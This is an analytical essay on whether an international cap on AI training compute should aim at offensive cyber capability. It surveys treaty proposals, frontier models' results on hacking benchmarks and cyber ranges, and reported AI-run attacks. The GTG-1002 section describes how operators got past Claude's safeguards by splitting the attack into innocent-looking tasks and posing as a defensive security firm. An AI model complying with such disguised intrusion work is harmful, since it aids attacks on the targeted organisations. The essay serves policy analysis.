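# Should an international limit on AI training compute aim to prevent offensive cyber capability?

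## What would it mean to base a compute cap on cyber capability?

A compute cap is a proposed international rule that would forbid anyone from training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a fixed amount of computation. No state has adopted one. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several since 2023, mostly to guard against a system that outperforms people at every mental task and escapes their control. States could in principle base the cap instead on offensive cyber capability, a more familiar danger, which is the ability to find flaws in software and use them to break into other people's computers. They would then have to justify the limit differently, and would probably set it at a different level.

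### Training compute

The models in question are very large sets of numbers called parameters. A computer uses them to process text in fragments called tokens and predict what comes next. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

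For most language models a short formula gives a serviceable estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Each token takes about two operations per parameter on its way through the model, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. Only "active" parameters count because many recent models send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives 3 × 10^24 for the same model.

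The formula covers pre-training, the long first phase. Developers then add post-training, in which they might, for example, reward the model for solving programming problems. Whether those operations count towards a cap depends on how the drafters define training. Scher and colleagues include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in their definition of a training run. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would limit all the computation behind a model's output, including the computation used to run the model. An appendix also counts the computation used to prepare data and to produce any earlier AI output that went into the work, stopping only where a person has significantly changed the input. The same cap is therefore somewhat tighter under Aguirre's definition than in a treaty that counts only training.

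*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Scher draft's team at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says it would be preferable to limit capabilities directly rather than training compute. But nobody can establish a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, so they are unlikely to exceed a compute limit by accident. Inspectors who monitor the chips can also check the figure without taking the developer's word. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs roughly a million dollars and would take two years on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). A faster run needs more chips, which gives inspectors something to look for, although hidden clusters are a problem for every version of a compute cap.

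The team concedes that compute tracks capability only roughly. Better data and algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year, and the effects of post-training and longer running time are less well understood than those of pre-training.

Governments have already written compute thresholds into law, but developers who exceeded them only had to file reports or accept scrutiny, and could continue training. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

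### Three cyber abilities

"Cyber capability" covers skills that a cap might affect quite differently. Suppose a hospital runs a program that receives scanned documents from outside clinics.

Finding a vulnerability would mean reading that program's code and noticing that it reserves memory for a 256-character file name but never checks the length of the name the sender supplies. If the maintainers do not know of the flaw, it is a zero-day. Nobody has broken into anything at this stage, and the maintainers would welcome a report.

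Developing an exploit means turning the flaw into a working attack. In this example, the attacker would send a file name well over 256 characters long, so that the extra characters overwrite the memory that determines which instruction the computer runs next. The hospital's machine would then run the attacker's instructions. Many flaws never become working exploits because protections in modern operating systems make the program crash instead.

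An intrusion is the whole operation. The attacker uses the exploit to get onto the document server, finds an administrator's password stored there, uses it to log in to the patient database, and copies the records out before anyone notices. The new exploit is only one step, and often the attacker could skip it, because a stolen password or an old flaw the hospital hadn't patched would also let them in.

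A model can have one of these three abilities without the others. One model might be superb at finding flaws in code but lose its way in a real network after a few machines. Another might carry out a competent intrusion with published exploits but never discover a flaw of its own. Finding flaws is also the hardest of the three to describe as an offence, since programmers do much the same thing when they check their own work. If a cap "against hacking" doesn't name the ability it targets, two governments could sign it while meaning different things.

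### The proposals and their ceilings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four specify compute thresholds. The four are Aguirre's essay, the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the "Compute Pause Button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and co-authors, 2025). The comparison distinguishes strict thresholds, above which training is illegal, from lower ones at which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring. Miotti had earlier drafted a separate treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), whose main provision was a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold.

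| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and co-authors, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, counting all computation behind an output | 10^25 FLOP |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. Training DeepSeek-V3 again would be illegal under the first row's ceiling but would use about a third of one per cent of the compute allowed under the last. Koopmanschap and Barten list the second row's 10^25 as a strict ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues, in their discussion of thresholds, describe it more loosely as an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals that triggers closer scrutiny.

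Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which their draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They list wide-scale cyberattacks by malicious users among the risks of advanced AI, but rank that whole group of risks below loss of control because humanity could probably survive them. They expect a halt to reduce misuse as a side benefit. They come closest to a cyber argument when they answer the objection that society could build better defences. They reply that it may one day be possible to harden all critical infrastructure, but that there will probably be a period when AI systems can attack it and have not yet finished hardening it. This is a respectable reason for a temporary cap, but they do not use it to derive a number for the cap.

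The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team based its ceiling of 10^24 on the compute behind models that were near the frontier in August 2025, setting it slightly lower to leave some margin for progress in algorithms. Its companion post describes the ceiling as far below the frontier models of the day, which the team judged not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense". The team's list of abilities that today's models may be approaching includes help with biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research, but not hacking. Its judgement can't be applied to cyber attacks, because a model can be nowhere near superintelligence and still be good at breaking into hospital networks.

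Al Ramiah and colleagues list cyberattacks alongside mass disinformation, help with biological and chemical weapons, economic disruption and the permanent loss of human control. Elsewhere they mention attacks on critical infrastructure. Their stated aim is to stop anyone from training "dangerously powerful" systems in general, and they give cyber no special weight.

Aguirre aims his 10^27 cap at runaway superintelligence, and explains the number by saying that it exceeded the compute of any system trained by then. He calls a compute limit a "somewhat blunt tool" that, unless it is quite low, will probably not prevent general AI powerful enough to cause acute harm. For those harms he turns to legal liability and to licences that grow stricter with capability, and he suggests that an expert virology system should face a stricter tier even if it can do little else. The same reasoning seems to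 apply to an expert hacking system. On this view, cyber risk belongs mainly with the licensing authority, and using the cap itself to address it would mean setting it far below 10^27. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as having aims similar to his own, pursued through a single international body that would carry out all frontier development.

A cyber-based cap is still coherent. Negotiators would have to pick a test of cyber ability and a score they consider intolerable, find the least training compute with which anyone has reached that score, and set the cap some distance below it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest something similar for capability in general. They reject tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger for a pause, because such tests miss dangers that nobody has thought of, but they would use a broad set of tests to lower the compute threshold whenever a model reached a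 given standard with less compute than before. Their objection to testing is weaker for a single known danger such as hacking. The cap would still be an estimate, and it would become outdated as training methods improved.

### Prevent, freeze or roll back

The purpose of a cap also depends heavily on whether anyone has already trained a model with the ability in question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team says a threshold might aim either to prevent superintelligence or to stop AI from advancing at all past its present frontier. Its example is someone worried about jobs, who might want the second because even a small improvement could do harm. A cap based on cyber capability could have a third purpose, to take away an ability that already exists.

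A compute cap could aim to prevent models from gaining a hacking ability that none yet has. For example, if no model could break into a well-defended bank nine times out of ten without human help, a cap could try to keep it that way. A freeze would try to hold models' hacking skill at whatever level it has reached on the day the agreement takes effect. A rollback would leave the world with models worse at hacking than those it already has.

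Arms control offers precedents for more than one of these, and Scher and colleagues cite several. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, which hindered the development of larger warheads but did not remove existing ones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what the navies already had, so the signatories had to scrap dozens of capital ships. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is closer in effect to the test ban. Dozens of models already exceed it, as the navies exceeded their limits, but nobody has to scrap them.

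Under the draft, people may keep using any model that existed before the agreement, whatever its training compute. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these, so anyone can keep a copy, and the drafters conclude that no one could feasibly stop people from using them. They also consider it legitimate to keep running existing commercial services such as ChatGPT. But the draft would restrict modification by treating any further training of an older model as post-training, which has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP, or about three per cent of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-V3.

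Allowing existing models to stay in use is a sensible concession in a treaty against superintelligence, given the drafters' view that those models are not dangerous in that way, but in a treaty against hacking it may permit the capability the treaty is meant to prevent. Every cyber ability that models had at signing would remain in lawful use, so the date of the agreement would matter more than its compute limit. Nor would the treaty completely freeze cyber capability at that level. The training cap does not cover improvements that leave a model's parameters unchanged, so a user could still give an old model better tools, clearer instructions or more time to work. An extra 10^23 FLOP of training devoted entirely to security tasks might also improve a model's cyber ability considerably.

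The draft could account for cyber capability in one other place, its monitoring of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The treaty's technical body would monitor these runs and could pause any that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not specify which capabilities would qualify, so the parties could include hacking without changing the compute ceiling. This would help only with new models.

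A true rollback needs more than a training cap. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by being run, governments must control its use as well as the training of its successors, and that this would take more invasive measures than the ones they propose. Aguirre concludes that the time to stop is before the dangerous system exists, because a capability that has spread is extremely hard to withdraw. A company cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have downloaded, although it can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers.

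Negotiators would also have to decide how reliable an attack tool must be to concern them, and who they want to stop from having the model. A criminal gang that tries a thousand hospitals with a tool that works once in a hundred attempts gets into about ten of them, which may be enough. An intelligence service that wants to enter one particular ministry unnoticed needs far better odds. The lower the success rate negotiators want to prevent, the lower they will probably have to set the cap. The cap would apply equally to the hospital's security staff, the firm that maintains its software, the gang and the military, because training compute doesn't indicate who will use the model. Someone who objects only to the gang having the model has a reason to control access, but needs a further argument for stopping everyone from training it.

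The proposal is therefore fairly demanding. States would forbid training above some level of compute so that nobody, including governments and defenders, has a model that can break into a defended network and achieve the goal of the intrusion without human direction, often enough to be useful to an attacker. A proposal to stop models from finding vulnerabilities at all would be stricter still. A ban on training new models would not remove any ability that models in circulation already have.

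## What can the strongest models already do in hacking tests?

The best public evidence of what models can already do comes from tests in which researchers build a target, have a model attack it and record how far the model gets. Models from the American company Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, dominate the results. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to roughly 50 companies, citing safety. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 that spring, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and, in the autumn, the stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

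### Intrusion

A cyber range is a group of connected computers that imitates an organisation's network. Testers put the model on one machine, give it an objective and count how many steps of the attack it completes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called "The Last Ones" to resemble a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance (working out which machines exist and what they do) to control of the whole network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

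Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps over all ten, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. The institute then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and no model had finished it before. The first version of Mythos Preview had got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so that failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

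Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and for 6 in 10 the range is about 26 to 88. The scores therefore show that a model can carry out the whole attack without help, but not that the newer version is twice as good.

Both ranges were easier to attack than most real networks. The model started with access that a real attacker would have had to gain, nobody was defending the machines, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not tell whether it would succeed against good defences. On the harder CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tests from the security company Irregular, Anthropic's later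 Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview 29.2 per cent, according to figures collected in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on its next range, "Zero Energy", with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike in The Last Ones, the builders planted no route for the model to find, and they followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that they expected the range to defeat every model released in 2026.

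Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a range, a simulated network that imitates a company doing sensitive research. The company's Windows accounts and machines sit in three separate administrative systems, for corporate, management and research use. Each model had a network connection but no login, and had to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research machines. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

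The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of around 78 per cent, but at these prices an attacker could afford to repeat a failed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models found routes its staff had not deliberately included. The models also devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

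However, a wrong setting on the range's router let the models pass themselves off as machines already inside the network, so they could skip breaking into the outward-facing computers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute as saying they began from "a position of assumed compromise". The test is therefore little evidence of whether they can get into a hardened network from outside, which bears directly on what a cap should target. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still never finished, so the mistake doesn't explain the gap between the models.

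The defences had gaps as well. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. The testers had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in memory, because it worked badly on the simulated machines. Attackers often steal such secrets to move through a network. However, the range had no real users to trick and none of the forgotten old equipment that makes many companies easy to enter. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, but said the result was neither proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation nor evidence that it could evade a capable security team.

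Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100 per cent on exercises in attacking networks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion exercises, Astra averaged 52 per cent and Sol 51. The exercises were short and the results come from one firm, but they suggest that skill at avoiding detection has not risen along with skill at attacking networks.

### Exploits

In tests of exploit development, testers give the model a flaw and ask it for a working attack. In the earlier hospital example, they would supply the document program, point out the unchecked file name and see whether the model could take over the machine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports Anthropic's results on three such tests.

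ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a version of V8 that still has the flaw, together with the repair, and up to 300 turns to write an attack. An automatic checker looks for 16 separate capabilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. To get from the first to the last, the model must escape a sandbox, a barrier meant to confine the damage when part of V8 goes wrong. Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox in more than half the cases and gained the ability to run any code for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model gained that ability for any flaw under the standard set-up, though one did for two flaws with its developer's private scaffold. The 21 counts the best of several attempts at each flaw,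 since each model had three trials in each of two versions of the test.

ExploitGym is a broader test, with 898 repaired flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source programs. It is also easier in one respect, because the usual protections were switched off for the main comparison. Within two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview broke in through the intended flaw 157 times, and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if attempts that got in through a different flaw are counted. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17 per cent of all 898 flaws, but the ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws can be exploited in this way. Using the middle of that estimate, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27 per cent of the exploitable flaws.

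In the third test, SCONE-bench, the model had to find the flaw as well as exploit it. The targets were 12 smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and move money) that real thieves had robbed since January 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview robbed all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. With so few targets, one or two contracts that held a lot of money could account for much of that gap.

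Anthropic had an interest in these results because it had already cited Mythos Preview's skill at exploits to justify restricting the model. It ran its own models on ExploitBench but gave the transcripts to the researchers behind the benchmark, who checked them. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, described an attack that he and another specialist had considered and dismissed as too complicated. Mythos Preview had carried it out with no published example to copy.

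OpenAI later reported ExploitBench scores of 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the score is the average share of the 16 capabilities achieved, Sol may have fallen short of the highest one in many attacks, while Astra must have reached it every time. Penligent, a security vendor, rightly cautions that the test supplies the flaw, so even a perfect score doesn't measure whether a model can find one in unfamiliar software.

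### Epoch's cyber index

Scores on separate tests are hard to compare, because developers choose different tests and the easy ones soon stop telling strong models apart. The research organisation Epoch AI dealt with this in June 2026 by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measures of exploit building, into one index. It adapted its general capabilities index, which in outline estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that

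expected score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50 per cent. Models that took different tests can be compared if the tests overlap enough. The curve relating capability to score flattens near the top, so on an easy benchmark a large difference in capability makes only a small difference in score.

That flattening explains some of the early scepticism about Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had matched it on several benchmarks, but models were already scoring close to the maximum on these. Some of the comparisons had also used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that really was about as good as GPT-5.5. When Epoch added the harder tests and the version that Anthropic's partners received in April, Mythos Preview scored well above the trend.

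Epoch fitted a straight line to the index since early 2025 and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of it, meaning that at the earlier pace a model this capable would have arrived about 7 months later. The 90 per cent interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so it is fairly certain that the model was ahead of the trend, but not by how much. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of the lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges. Epoch left out the newer version's result on Cooling Tower because it had no average score for it, which if anything lowered its estimate.

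### Discovery

Epoch could not find an unsaturated public benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code. A fair test needs a list of flaws to find, but published flaws may be in a model's training data, and undiscovered ones can't be listed. Many benchmarks avoid this problem by describing the flaw to the model. CyberGym, for example, describes 1,507 old flaws and requires only an input that crashes the program. Epoch suspects that the strongest models have essentially reached its ceiling. The closest thing to a discovery test was a private Anthropic test, which also gives credit for exploits. On that test, Mythos 5 triggered a crash 80 per cent of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5 per cent.

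The Decoder reports that in the security company XBOW's own tests, Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55 per cent fewer when it could read the source code. Mythos Preview found about 11 vulnerabilities for every one it missed, and GPT-5.5 found roughly 7.5, which are success rates of about 92 and 88 per cent. XBOW also found that access to the running system often mattered more than access to the code, since many flaws arise from how people configure and combine programs. Giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

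Use outside the laboratory also does not settle how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access, reported many more flaws after they received the model, but they were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million in free usage between them. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from the extra searching. It also had evidence that earlier models, and according to one start-up even small open ones, could recognise some of the same flaws. It concluded that Mythos Preview may be comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, that earlier models were already very good at it, and that the clearer improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

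A cap on training compute may not stop models from finding serious security flaws. If models much weaker than Mythos Preview can already find them given enough attempts, a cap near the present frontier would not prevent discovery. It might only keep the work more expensive.

### The pace of improvement

AISI also tracks progress by the length of task a model can handle. It estimates how long an expert would need for each of a set of self-contained exercises, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

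Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and its exercises could not settle the question. The longest exercise would take an expert 12 hours, only six would take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had to limit each model to 2.5 million tokens per task because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a usable figure. It had timed human experts on over a third of the exercises, and the other durations were estimates.

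An independent study by Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a similar pace. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. After Zero Energy, the institute called progress since April "striking" and said there was no evidence that it would slow, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. That judgement is based largely on one company's models, and the institute has not yet published results for any other company's on the new range. All these rates measure progress over time, but to set a cap, negotiators would need to know how much training compute each step took.

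### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models under its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model is "Critical" for cyber capability if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models one step lower, at "High", but in August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI assessed Astra again before its release in September, using benchmarks and expert judgement, and rated it Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating in November.

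The outside evidence on this is mixed. Irregular found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but did not find that it could successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI said that Zero Energy supported the Critical rating for both models. These findings may be compatible, since "hardened" has no agreed meaning and Zero Energy had strong security settings but no one monitoring it. Still, if states wrote "hardened targets" into a treaty without defining the term, they could disagree about whether Astra had already passed the treaty's threshold.

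### What a cap could still prevent

It is too late to prevent models from developing exploits, and probably too late to prevent them from discovering vulnerabilities, at least for anyone willing to pay for repeated searches. A training cap could at best hold both abilities near their present level, and the tests suggest that even this would be hard. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token budget, and a newer version of the same model did better than the first. The cap that Scher and colleagues drafted would not limit gains from using more tokens, and it might still permit gains from new versions of an existing model.

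A preventive cap has more left to prevent when it comes to intrusion. No model in these tests has entered a hardened network from outside and reached its goal while a competent security team was looking for it. Intelligence services would want that ability for covert operations, and critical infrastructure would be most at risk from it. But nobody has shown that the Astra models lack it. AISI describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do, and it plans a version of Zero Energy in which the model can start outside the network. The next round of tests could therefore show that models already have this ability, in which case a cap would be too late to prevent it.

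A compute cap could also slow the spread of an ability that a few companies already have. Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that the NCSC estimates open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind the frontier, which would let anyone download a model with Astra's level of skill during 2027. A cap low enough to stop open-weight developers from reaching that level might keep the ability on company servers, but it would have to take effect within months, which treaties rarely do.

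## Do the reported AI-run attacks of 2025 and 2026 support a cap?

In AISI's tests, nobody defended the networks, and a failed attempt had no consequences for the attacker. Since August 2025, companies and governments have also reported attacks on real organisations in which a model carried out much of the attack. These reports leave little doubt that people use models to break into real networks. They support a compute cap less strongly, because most of the attackers used models that the proposed caps would have allowed, or that already existed and would have stayed in use.

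### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent (a model that runs in a loop, uses software tools and chooses its own next step). The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and alerted the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gives no exact number. If a handful means about five, the group got into about one target in six.

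People chose each target and started a scaffold they had already built. The scaffold split the operation into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the operators told Claude it was helping a security firm with a defensive test. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. A person had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to get deeper into a network, and the final choice of what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated in a shorter announcement that each campaign needed perhaps four to six human decisions of this kind.

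The most often repeated figure is that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The full report applies it to "tactical operations", while the announcement applies it to the whole campaign. The narrower claim is easier to defend. Anthropic inferred the share from the pace and volume of requests, did not publish the calculation, and seems to have left out the labour of building the scaffold. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the scaffold was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. He thought the operation would have needed about ten people without Claude. Anthropic first wrote in the announcement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several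 per second.

Claude's errors slowed the attackers. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The critics, and what they imply for a cap

Security researchers objected within days. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise the same attacker. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) pointed out that without indicators, nobody could check whether they had been a victim too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, credited Anthropic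 for coming forward but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done just as well.

Others doubted that the model would have complied so readily. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* why attackers should get what they want from these models 90 per cent of the time when other users do not. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the US senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack, meaning that AI companies were using the scare to obtain rules that suit them.

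Anthropic has answered some of this criticism. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. That helps those recipients, but the public cannot check the indicators. The company also concedes in its report that the attackers used common tools. Nearly all were open-source programs for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a network to find its weak points), and the attackers focused their own programming on connecting them to Claude.

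Anthropic gains when people believe its models are powerful, but it was also admitting that a foreign intelligence operation had talked its way past the company's safeguards. The commercial interest seems a good reason to discount the 80 to 90 per cent figure, but not to doubt that the campaign took place.

The attribution to China is harder to judge from outside. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, targets that would suit the Chinese security ministry, and operators who kept office hours and took weekends off. China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would pick a closely watched American model, and suggested the group wanted people to notice.

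If the sceptics are right that ordinary tools could have done most of the work, much the same campaign would have happened without this model, and a compute cap would have prevented little. If Anthropic is right about how much of the work the model did, a cap could have mattered, but only if it had stopped developers from training the model. Anthropic doesn't name the version of Claude or disclose its training compute, but Aguirre's ceiling was above every system trained by then, so it would probably have allowed the model. If states had signed the draft by Scher and colleagues on the day Anthropic published its report, the attackers' model would have remained lawful because it already existed.

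Banning accounts did stop the group's use of Claude, at least through those accounts, since Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls.

### Extortion and borrowed skill

Three months before the espionage report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code in an extortion operation, stealing data from at least 17 organisations and threatening to publish it unless they paid. People directed the work throughout, which is why Anthropic later called GTG-1002 an escalation. The intrusions began through remote-access connections that were already compromised, so the model had less to do, and a weaker one might well have been enough.

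Another case in the same publication bears more directly on a cap. A seller with only basic coding skills used AI to generate ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and offered it for sale. The model supplied programming ability that the seller lacked, but to remove that ability, a cap would probably have had to rule out the ordinary coding assistants of 2025.

Anthropic published further cases in September 2026, covering December 2025 to August 2026. They include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. That conclusion makes it more important to know who can obtain a capable model.

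### Attacks with open-weight models

In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free scaffold for penetration testing. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX contains no model. The user connects one, and ARTEX gives it a command line, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. The developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies were already circulating.

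The American security company CrowdStrike reported that month that a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. The group ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek's model and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

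It is unclear how many of the 200 targets the group got into. CrowdStrike's written report confirms that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company also told CyberScoop about 140 were compromised, but that figure includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from under 5 to about 70 per cent.

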